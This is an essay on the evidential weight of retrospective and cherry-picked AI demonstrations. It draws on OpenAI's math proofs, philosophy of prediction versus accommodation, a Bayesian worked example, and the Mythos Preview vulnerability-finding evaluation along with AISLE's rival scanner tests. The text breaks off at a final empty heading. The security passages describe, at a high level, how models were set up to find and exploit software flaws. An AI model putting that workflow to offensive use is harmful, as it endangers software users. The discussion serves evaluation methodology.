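# How much weight retrospective demonstrations should carry in AI capability claims

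## What a retrospective demonstration is

A retrospective demonstration is evidence about what an AI system can do, where someone selected, built or scored the evidence after learning the relevant outcome. In a prospective test, the testers settle the questions, the system and the scoring before anyone involved knows the outcome. People use both to support capability claims, which are statements that a system can do some task under stated conditions and with stated help. Developers use these claims in advertising, and also rely on them when deciding whether a system is safe enough to release.

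OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which appeared around 1 August 2026, is a typical case. It presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had been open for a decade or more, all from an unreleased model named Astra. OpenAI put the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Each result came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. OpenAI said that the mathematical arguments came from the system and that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts. It did not say how many problems Astra had tried and failed to solve, or how it had chosen these ten. The software developer Simon Willison noticed at once that the failed attempts had been left out. On his blog, Willison (2026) also asked for the prompts that OpenAI's staff had given the model.

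Some of the help came from people who had never used the system. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that mathematicians had traced key ideas in two of the ten proofs to papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had written that the problems had seen no progress for at least ten years, but later changed the wording. This doesn't make the proofs less correct, but readers of the first version would have credited the model with more than it did.

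### Four forms

A selected success is a run that worked, shown without the runs that failed. For example, a robotics firm might film forty attempts at folding a shirt and post only the one that worked. A rediscovered result is a finding that science already had and that a system reaches again, as when a model given old papers on stomach ulcers proposes the bacterium that doctors identified decades ago. A predicted past event is a "forecast" of something that has already happened. An investment firm might tell a model to imagine that it is January 2020, and the model then warns of a pandemic. The remaining form is an evaluation that its makers build or adjust after seeing results, as when a team sees its model lose to a rival on an exam, drops the geometry questions as badly worded, and publishes the new total.

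Knowledge of the outcome gets into this evidence in two ways. In the shirt and exam examples, the people who choose what to show know the outcome. In the ulcer and pandemic examples, the model may also contain that knowledge, because its training data probably covered both. Telling a model to forget what it knows does not reliably remove the knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), one of several works on this problem, reports that models did far better on events from before the end of their training data than on later ones, although human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard.

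Many tests are retrospective in some respects and prospective in others. On 5 February 2026 eleven mathematicians posed ten research problems under the name First Proof, and the results came out on 14 February, as Scientific American reported. The AI companies had no say in the choice of problems, but the rest of the design was loose. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model was still in training that week and solved more of the problems as the training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and for some problems they published the best of a few attempts. OpenAI judged at least five of the ten proofs likely to be correct, one fewer than it first counted. It conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

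### Four kinds of claim

How much this matters depends on the claim the evidence is meant to support. An existence claim is that a system can do something at all, and a rate claim is that it does so a certain share of the time. A comparative claim is that it does so better than an alternative, such as a rival system, a human expert or an internet search. An absence claim is that the system cannot do it.

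One of the August results is a proof that non-sofic groups exist. (Groups are the objects mathematicians use to study symmetry, and a non-sofic group is one that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way.) The proof settles the existence claim that Astra could, at least once and with the help described, solve a long-open research problem. Selection does not weaken this claim, which would hold even if OpenAI had tried ten thousand other problems and failed at every one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this kind of success a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least this much.

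"Can" also has a stronger meaning, which readers easily assume. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". One proof does not meet that standard, because reliability is a success rate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, also distinguishes demonstrating a capability from establishing how often the system succeeds.

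For a later batch of proofs, OpenAI did report how many problems its model had attempted. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), issued in September by an independent group of mathematicians, asks AI companies to state how they chose their problems and how many others of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve. A week later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced hundreds of new results and said that the company was publishing statistics on the problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, a rate of about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which lowers the rate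 to about 6%, and that an earlier announcement had given 45%. These figures may be consistent, because a system's rate depends on the list of problems, the budget and the rule for what counts as solved. Ten showcased proofs don't specify any of these.

The comparative claim is unresolved for a different reason. Nobody gave group theorists, or a rival model, the same list of problems, time and papers. The human record can't replace that comparison, because the 2016 and 2019 papers suggest that people were getting closer to the answer themselves.

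The ten proofs do not show what Astra cannot do. Astra may have failed to solve the problems missing from the list, or OpenAI may never have posed them. Even the 3,600 or so problems without a result in October were not necessarily beyond that model's reach. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, whereas OpenAI had spent millions of dollars of computing on a single earlier problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which was solved.

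### How models learn and how people test them

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, and a program adjusts the numbers so that the model better predicts what comes next. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes both stages in more detail. If an answer was on the public internet during training, the training data may have included it.

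The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data should contain nothing. Developers publish these dates, but don't always define them the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page, defines the cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and gives February 2025 for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the same model's training data runs to July 2025. A tester who assumed the data ended in February would be wrong by five months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model has seen nothing later. One careful response is to test models only on material newer than all their cutoffs. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, takes all its tasks from papers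 that first appeared after June 2026, the latest cutoff among its eight models. It excluded 95 candidate papers because earlier preprints existed.

*BioStudyBench* is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different systems can be compared on the same tasks. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that judging ability from a score is an inference, not a direct measurement. The score measures a model's answers to those particular questions, and further assumptions are needed to conclude that the model is good at biology. Contamination, where the test questions end up in the training data, is one common reason the conclusion fails.

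Many current tests evaluate agents, which are models run with software that lets them plan, keep notes, browse the web and run programs over many steps. This software is called scaffolding, and an agent's results depend on both the model and the scaffolding.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Barnett and Thiergart recount a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. With new scaffolding from another team, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly, so the original 5% was far below what the model could do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, conclude that a capability claim that doesn't specify the elicitation used applies only to the configuration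 tested.

The stakes are highest in dangerous-capability evaluations, which look for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes these from ordinary benchmarks, which test whether a model can perform a task. It says a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools the actor already has. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but a novice would still lack centrifuges and fissile material.

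Developers run these evaluations before release because the results help to decide which safeguards a model ships with, and because nobody can recall a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) once outsiders can download them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a mechanism that hands queries on some topics to a less capable model, because its skills in areas like cybersecurity could otherwise have caused serious damage. Anthropic also relied on its own assessments when it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. A decision to omit such protections would rest on an absence claim, and the buffer-overflow episode shows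 that such claims are fragile.

### Why evidence after the fact is so common

Researchers mostly have innocent reasons for testing models on past events. Questions about the past already have answers, so a researcher can score a thousand of them in an afternoon, while a forecast about next summer can't be scored until then. By that time the model may be out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, 84 days later, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* now lists the older model as "legacy". A six-month test that began on the day of Fable 5's release would have been less than halfway through when Fable 5.1 replaced it as the top Fable model.

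Slow evidence misleads in a different way. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models in 12,668 academic papers with the best publicly available model at the time of testing. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the median paper's model trailed by 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Part of that difference may come from guesses about test dates, which few papers include. In the 746 papers that do, the median gap was 3.52 points. They estimated that a little over half of abstracts nevertheless stated their conclusions about "AI" as a whole. A claim in such an abstract that AI cannot do something may be based on tests of a cheap model with its best features turned off.

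Researchers have tried to get some of the rigour of prospective tests while keeping some of the speed of retrospective ones. Preregistration is a public, dated record of hypotheses, methods and analysis made before data collection, as Gringras and Salahshoor did for their audit. In a forecasting tournament, people or models put probabilities on the same open questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Replication is a new test of an earlier claim with new data or new runs, preferably by other people. It depends on access. Mathematicians can check every proof in OpenAI's October release, but nobody outside the company can rerun the model on the same 4,000 problems to see how many it solves.

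## When evidence gathered after the fact counts for less

Since the nineteenth century, philosophers of science have disagreed about whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than fitting one already known. William Whewell thought it did, because a theory could hardly get a surprising result right by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that fulfilled predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not make much of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes both views. Philosophers now call Whewell's view predictivism, and use the word accommodation for shaping a theory to fit known results.

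Most of this literature is about planets, light and chemical elements. With AI, the hypothesis is a capability claim, and the evidence is often that the system succeeded at least once. Philosophers have proposed several reasons why a success picked out afterwards might support the claim less than one predicted in advance.

### What a correct prediction reveals

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, asks readers to imagine two people who predict that the 100th toss of an ordinary coin will be heads. One makes the prediction after watching the first 99 tosses and reading back the results. The other wrote down all 100 results before anyone tossed the coin, and got the first 99 right. Both have made the same claim about the 100 tosses, and the same 99 results agree with it, but the people Maher asked put the chance of heads at around one half in the first case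 and close to certainty in the second.

Maher's explanation is that Bob must have some method that works. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2^99, or about 1 in 6 × 10^29. Even someone who initially thought that only one person in a trillion could foresee coin tosses should conclude that Bob can. Ann could get her 99 results right just by writing them down after seeing the tosses.

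Maher then derived a general version from probability theory, for the simple case where a method either always works or does no better than chance. A correct prediction raises the probability that the method is reliable, which in turn raises the probability of whatever else the method produced. The proof depends on some assumptions. Without them, prediction can add nothing, as when we already know that the method is reliable or that it is random. It can even count against a claim. For example, if the experimenter secretly knows the 100th toss and asks for a full set of predictions only when that toss was tails, Bob's prediction of heads is certain to be wrong.

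Timing matters to Maher because it is evidence about the method. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, therefore classes Maher as a "weak" predictivist, who values prediction as a sign of some other good feature. Maher's argument suits AI unusually well because a capability claim is itself a claim about how well a method works, whereas a chemist mostly wants to know whether the hypothesis is true and cares about the method as a means to that.

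Maher's historical example is the periodic table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev described three undiscovered elements in detail, and chemists were sceptical. Their confidence in the remaining predictions rose sharply after the discovery of gallium, which matched one of the descriptions. Mendeleev's table had 62 elements, and Maher argues that a 63rd could not have changed so many minds merely by being one more data point. But Douglas and Magnus conclude in *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, that nobody has established how much chemists were persuaded by the predictions rather than by the table's fit with chemistry they already knew.

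Two studies have tested whether people prefer predictions to explanations made after the fact. For *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers. Most natural scientists and philosophers preferred theories that had predicted something new, but social scientists did not. For *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation*, Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023) gave 101 members of the public a story about two doctors. One named a disease and predicted which three of twenty routine tests would come back positive. The other named a different disease after seeing the same results. Participants rated the predicting doctor as more reliable, but there was weaker evidence that they thought the predicted diagnosis more probable. When they explained their probabilities, 29 favoured the prediction, 13 favoured the diagnosis made after the results,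 and 59 had no preference. These studies describe how an audience is likely to react to a successful prediction, but they don't establish how it should react.

The coin example has also drawn objections. The encyclopedia describes a variation by the philosopher Marc Lange in which the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Ann and Bob both predict that the 100th will continue the pattern, and there is little reason to trust Bob more. Lange infers that Bob seemed more trustworthy in the original example because the sequence looked random. Such a sequence gives Ann no reason to expect any particular next toss, but Bob's success suggests a hidden pattern. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), John Worrall rejects Lange's explanation but also denies that Maher has found any scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

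Others, including Horwich in *Probability and Evidence*, deny that timing is relevant. Maher reconstructs Horwich's argument. Suppose we learn that some scientists insisted on a theory that would fit their data. According to Horwich, the only part of this that bears on the theory's truth is that the theory fits the data, which we would know anyway. Maher replies that Horwich has restated his conclusion instead of arguing for it, since the dispute is about whether the scientists' insistence also bears on the theory's truth.

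John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He explained that it seems real because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, which makes the hypothesis more credible. Colin Howson, a Bayesian philosopher, later made the argument in terms of probability. He compared two general theories that are equally probable at the start. One implies a result outright, while the other has an adjustable quantity, which its supporters set by looking at the result. The adjusted version says more than the general theory behind it, so it cannot be more probable than that theory and will usually be less probable. Both the adjusted version and the first theory fit the result, so the adjusted version usually remains less probable, regardless of when the result was obtained.

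I find no error in this argument, but it does not refute weak predictivism, because Keynes and Howson assume a judge who knows what grounds each side had. Without that knowledge, a judge can still learn something about those grounds from whether the claim came before the evidence.

### Evidence that helped to build the hypothesis

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, also regards the date of the evidence as a historical accident. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory did not explain. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure for the shift, and Worrall says Einstein had not used that figure to construct the theory. The figure therefore counts in full as evidence for the theory, even though it was already known.

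Worrall objects to fitting a theory to the evidence by hand. Some creationists, for example, explain the fossil record by saying that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-like patterns already in the rocks. This account agrees with every fossil ever found, because its supporters read off from the fossils what God must have put there. A natural rule is that nobody may use the same data both to build a hypothesis and to support it. Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" if nobody used it to build the hypothesis.

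The rule against using the same evidence both to form a hypothesis and to support it is too strict if taken literally. Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and estimates the proportion from the draws. The same draws suggested the estimate and support it, and nobody would object. In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl similarly consider the ban on double use too crude for climate science.

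Worrall answers that such evidence gives support only for people who already accept the underlying theory. A physicist can't work out the wavelength of a sodium lamp from the wave theory of light alone, but can find it by passing the light through two slits and measuring the gaps between the bright bands. The measurement settles the wavelength for anyone who accepts the wave theory, but it gives a sceptic no reason to accept the theory, just as the fossils give nobody a reason to become a creationist. If the physicist then uses that wavelength to calculate correctly what the same light will do at a single slit, the sceptic does have a reason to accept the theory.

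A team might try dozens of prompts on fifty exam questions and keep the prompt with the best score. That score is a good reason to prefer the prompt to the others, but a much weaker reason to believe that the model knows the subject, because the team picked the prompt for its score. A real test would use the same prompt on fifty different questions, which could come from a ten-year-old exam as long as the model had never seen it.

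Schindler uses Worrall's argument to defend the importance of timing. If the worry is that theorists may have used the evidence to build their theory, only evidence that did not yet exist is sure to avoid it. Readers seldom know how a theory was built, so the date gives them a guarantee that they could not get otherwise. Worrall can reply that the evidence counts for less only if the theory needed it to fix some adjustable part, which readers can check by examining the theory. Schindler accepts that dates are irrelevant on this version of Worrall's view, but says that it is incompatible with Worrall's other version, which is about what the theorist actually did.

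I think Schindler's point matters more in practice for AI demonstrations. Outsiders can examine the wave theory to see which quantities it leaves open, but they cannot see the prompts a company tried and discarded. They can, however, check whether the company published its prediction before the event.

### Overfitting and severe tests

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) give a more technical explanation in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Measurements contain random error, so a curve wiggly enough to pass through every point on a graph fits the errors as well as the pattern. This is called overfitting, and it makes the curve a poor predictor of the next point. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when researchers fail to guard against overfitting.

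One way statisticians guard against overfitting is the Akaike information criterion. In the form the encyclopedia gives, it is the logarithm of the probability of the data on the model's best-fitting curve, minus the number of adjustable quantities in the model. Suppose a straight line with two adjustable quantities has a log probability of −12, and a curve with ten has −6. The curve fits the data more closely, but it scores −16 and the line scores −14, so the line will probably predict new data better.

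Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny built her theory on part of the data and correctly predicted the rest, whereas Annie built hers after seeing all of it. If we can see both theories and work out their scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. If we can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

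Douglas and Magnus object that the formula cannot replace prediction in practice. It holds only under certain assumptions, and it covers the step from raw measurements to a pattern but not the larger step from patterns to a theory. Scientists also never have the complete information that would make predictions unnecessary. Their objection seems right for most AI claims too, because there is no accepted way to count the adjustable quantities in a demonstration when staff chose the task, wrote the prompt and decided when to stop.

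Deborah Mayo (2014) argues in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* that data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it and if so good a fit would have been very improbable were the hypothesis false. She calls this a severe test. A researcher might check twenty unrelated factors for a link with some disease and report whichever one passes the usual 5% threshold. The reported link would fit the data, but the test would not be severe, because the chance that at least one factor passes by luck is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

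Mayo allows a hypothesis to be formed after the evidence is gathered. She once found a dent in her parked Camaro and searched nearby for a car with a matching tail fin. When she found one, the police had its driver back into the Camaro again. The fin fitted perfectly, and it had silver paint chips on it. Mayo built her hypothesis entirely from the evidence, but a match that good would have been very unlikely with the wrong car.

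Hitchcock and Sober thought that this requirement would rule out ordinary measurement. Anyone who weighs an object and reports the reading is certain to report a weight that fits the reading, whatever the object really weighs. Mayo replies that this confuses the probability of reporting a weight that fits the reading with the probability of reporting a false weight that fits it. The first is certain, but the second is low with a good scale, and severity depends on the second.

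Mayo also describes a procedure that fails the requirement completely. A researcher who keeps collecting data until zero falls outside the margin of error will eventually get that result, even if zero is the true value. A developer who reruns a task until the system succeeds does much the same. Mayo concedes that statisticians often have no general way to calculate how much such choices raise the risk of error, so a reader can't always adjust a selected result to account for them.

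Dellsén points out that someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to fudge the data to match it. Someone who fits a hypothesis to existing data has no such motive, so learning that a hypothesis was fitted to its data should make us slightly more confident that the data are genuine. Similarly, a company that has announced what its model will do next month has a motive to score the answers generously, which is a reason to let outsiders do the scoring.

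### Evidence that everyone already knows

Old evidence poses a puzzle for Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. On the standard account, evidence supports a hypothesis if learning it raises the hypothesis's probability. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this seems to prevent known facts from supporting any hypothesis, because a known fact already has a probability of 1 and learning it changes nothing. Mercury's orbit, which was already known, could then not have supported Einstein's theory, though nearly everyone thinks it did.

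Howson's solution was to ask how much the fact would raise the theory's probability for someone who did not know the fact but otherwise knew the same things. Worrall doubts that anyone can make this coherent, since it is hard to say what else such a person would believe. Mayo argues in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017) that Mercury's orbit was good evidence because it was old. Physicists had long been trying to explain it and had produced only contrived explanations.

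With AI systems, the puzzle comes partly from how the evidence is described. If a model "forecasts" a recession that happened years ago, the evidence about the model is its output, not the recession, which was already known. A reader can still ask how likely a model with no forecasting skill would be to produce that output. That question is also hypothetical, but a tester can often answer it by running a weaker model on the same task.

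### A worked example

Bayes' rule has a simple form when there are two hypotheses. Odds are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other, and evidence changes them by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a capable system succeeds at some task in 90% of tries, and an incapable one appears to succeed in 2%, through luck, hints in the prompt, or an answer that leaked into its training data. A reader thinks a new system has a 10% chance of being capable, or odds of 1 to 9.

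Suppose the developer announces a single try in advance, and it succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 45:9, so the reader should now be about 83% confident that the system is capable.

Suppose instead that the developer privately makes 100 tries and shows one success. The reader has learned that at least one of the 100 tries succeeded. A capable system would almost certainly succeed at least once. An incapable one fails every time with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so it succeeds at least once with probability 0.87. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15, and the reader's confidence should rise from 10% to about 11%. The video or transcript could be identical in the two cases.

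| Tries behind the one success shown | Chance that an incapable system has a success to show | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45 | 83% |
| 5 | 10% | 10.4 | 54% |
| 20 | 33% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 100 | 87% | 1.15 | 11% |

In Mayo's terms, the announced try was a severe test and the search through 100 tries was hardly a test. She doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses, so she would reject the last column. But both approaches depend on how often an incapable system would produce the same demonstration.

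Readers usually don't know how many tries the developer made. Someone who considers one try and 100 tries equally likely should use a ratio of about 2.1, which is much closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. This assumes the developer would have shown a success whenever there was one.

Publishing all 100 results restores the information. An incapable system should succeed about twice and a capable one about 90 times, so the two are almost impossible to confuse. A count of 37 or fewer successes favours "incapable", and 38 or more favours "capable". A full record can also show that neither description is right. If a system succeeded 30 times, it would be very unlike both, and readers would know roughly how often it works.

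The discount depends on how a success came to the reader's attention, and dates do not enter the arithmetic. If a developer correctly predicts on Monday that at least one of the coming week's 100 tries will succeed, the likelihood ratio is still 1.15. If an auditor draws one try at random from last year's complete logs and it is a success, the ratio is 45.

Timing matters indirectly, because people can use a known outcome to select results, and information about it may also reach the system. Suppose such leakage lets an incapable system succeed in 60% of tries. A capable system might then be only 1.5 times as likely to produce even a single announced success. Publishing every result would not help much if readers still assumed that an incapable system succeeds 2% of the time. Leakage is the main difficulty in testing AI forecasters on past events.

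Retrospective evidence therefore needs no discount when three conditions hold. First, readers would have been just as likely to learn of the result if the system had failed, for example because the report covers every attempt or a random sample of them. Second, the system could not have had any information about the outcome. Third, nobody adjusted the task or the scoring after seeing how the system did.

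The discount can also be too small to matter when an incapable system has almost no chance of success. If luck would produce a correct result once in a billion tries, the best of 100 tries still has a likelihood ratio of about ten million. OpenAI's proof about non-sofic groups is close to this case, since luck almost never produces a long, computer-checked proof. But a model given the key idea by its users might write out the proof quite often, and the evidence would then support a claim about what the model can do when given that idea.

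### Hindsight

In the example, the 2% was given, but in practice somebody has to estimate how likely an incapable system was to succeed, usually after seeing the answer, and people are bad at this.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the problem in 1975. Participants read a short account of an unfamiliar episode, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four ways it might have ended. Fischhoff told one group nothing more, and told each of the other groups that a different ending was the true one. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been. Participants who had been given an ending generally rated it more probable than the uninformed group did, and judged the details that pointed towards it more relevant. The effect remained when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending.

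Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found the same bias in memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the chances of various events on the trips. Afterwards, the students tried to recall their estimates. They tended to remember giving higher estimates than they had for events they believed had happened.

Judges of an AI demonstration know the outcome, as Fischhoff's informed groups did, and the resulting bias can mislead them in either direction. A judge who finds a discovery obvious in retrospect may give the system too little credit for reaching it. But a judge who knows that a bank collapsed may read a vague remark about "financial stress" as a clear warning, or miss strong hints at the answer in the prompt. Telling judges to ignore what they know is unlikely to be enough, since Fischhoff's participants could not do it. It is safer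 to have people who don't know the outcome read the system's answer and write down what it predicts.

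## Single successes shown to the public

A medical case report describes what happened to one patient. It can alert doctors to a new disease or a rare side effect, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common either one is. Likewise, a publicized AI success can show that a system has done a task at least once and give researchers a reason to run a proper test, but it is poor evidence of how often the system succeeds.

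### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to release to the public. The company gave access to selected firms and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, presented the evidence. They wrote that the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. (A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one.)

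Their examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The best known was a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, that let an outsider take full control of certain servers. The team had turned to unknown flaws partly because tests on known ones were hard to interpret. When they asked Mythos to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published attack guides. Nobody had published anything about the new flaws, so the model could not have remembered them.

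The team gave the model a program's source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked it in a short prompt to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. The team wrote that Mythos had found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw "fully autonomously", meaning that no human took part after the first request. For some of the browser attacks, however, the model produced a first version alone, and staff then worked with it to make the attack more serious.

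Carlini and colleagues also reported that they ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but they pointed out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The total is a better guide to the cost of a similar search, and it paid for several dozen other findings. The team also reported some failures. For example, in several thousand scans of Linux, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them.

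Two other results are better evidence about rates. In the first, the team gave Mythos 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those 40 worked. The team published two of these exploits, chosen as the best demonstrations of the model's abilities. A reader who saw only those two would not know how many other attempts had worked.

In the second test, the team ran several models once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Mythos took full control of ten programs, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Both models had the same targets and the same number of tries, so the result supports a comparison, but only with Anthropic's own earlier models.

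Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities, and publishing the others would have helped attackers. Most people also could not run the model. Instead, the team published hashes of some of its reports and exploits. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document with the same code. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the report existed in April. Until then, the hash does not show what the document contains, and the team conceded that the files could be empty. The hashes also do not show how many other reports were wrong.

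### AISLE's counter-demonstration

Within two days, the security firm AISLE published a response, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort took the FreeBSD function (a self-contained piece of code) that contained the flaw, added some background about its role, and asked eight small or cheap models to look for vulnerabilities. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens (words or parts of words). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one model worked out the whole problem.

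Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security work comes from the system built around a model rather than the model. Fort founded AISLE, which sells such a system, so the conclusion suits the company's business. Anthropic, which sells models, had an interest in the opposite conclusion.

Critics objected that recognising a flaw is a different task from finding it. Mythos had to search the core of FreeBSD, which has roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. AISLE's models did not have to search, because AISLE had learned the flaw's location from Anthropic's announcement. Fort had already said in the original article that the tests do not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

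A reader named Chase Brower then gave one of the small models the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort followed up by running six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. A warning was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present as when it was absent, which makes it of little use to someone searching thousands of functions.

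Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the critics' point. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and let each model try eight times. None gave a fully correct answer. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 came closest, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight tries. When Semgrep showed them only the function, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both did this every time.

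These results show how much the task changes when someone narrows the search first. They are weaker evidence about Mythos, because Semgrep did not run Mythos on the same files. The results also depended on the procedure. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file tries. But The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs for another firm, Vidoc Security, which divided the code into chunks for review.

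AISLE replied by building a scanner that reads a whole codebase, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. For every file, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the code does, uses the briefing to look for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times with a sceptical prompt. Fort tried six models in this scanner on the FreeBSD file that had contained the Mythos flaw.

| Test | What the models received | Flagged the FreeBSD flaw | Flagged it after the repair |
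|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | The program's source code | Yes, and exploited it | Not reported |
| Fort, first test | The flawed function and some background | 18 of 18 runs | 12 of 18 runs |
| Semgrep | The file containing the flaw | No fully correct answer in 40 tries | Not tested |
| Fort, with the scanner | The file and an automatic briefing | 13 of 18 runs | 1 of 18 runs |

Three of the models took part in both of Fort's tests, which allows a fairer comparison. Without the scanner, they flagged the flawed code in nine of nine runs and the repaired code in four of nine. With the scanner, they flagged the flawed code in six of nine runs and the repaired code in one of nine. The likelihood ratio rose from about 2 to 6, although nine runs are too few for a precise estimate. This supports Fort's view that the surrounding system matters a great deal.

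Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD core. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. Cheap models can therefore find new flaws without a human choosing the code for them.

The claim that they would have found the Mythos flaw is less secure, because Fort's evidence for it comes from the test on the single file. The scanner treats every file separately, so it would probably have raised the same warning during a full scan. But that warning would have been one of hundreds, and Fort did not report how highly it would have ranked or how many of the 30 to 40 examined findings were false.

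The reply also involves some selection. Fort tested the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and chose one to report in detail because the models detected it most reliably. Fort disclosed this and said the scanner would probably miss many of AISLE's more complex findings.

AISLE later compared itself with Anthropic by counting published flaws. Fort reports in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* that FreeBSD issued eight security advisories in April 2026, and that each company had found the flaws behind three of them. But the two teams had different staff, budgets and backlogs, so the count reveals little about the models they used.

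### What independent tests found

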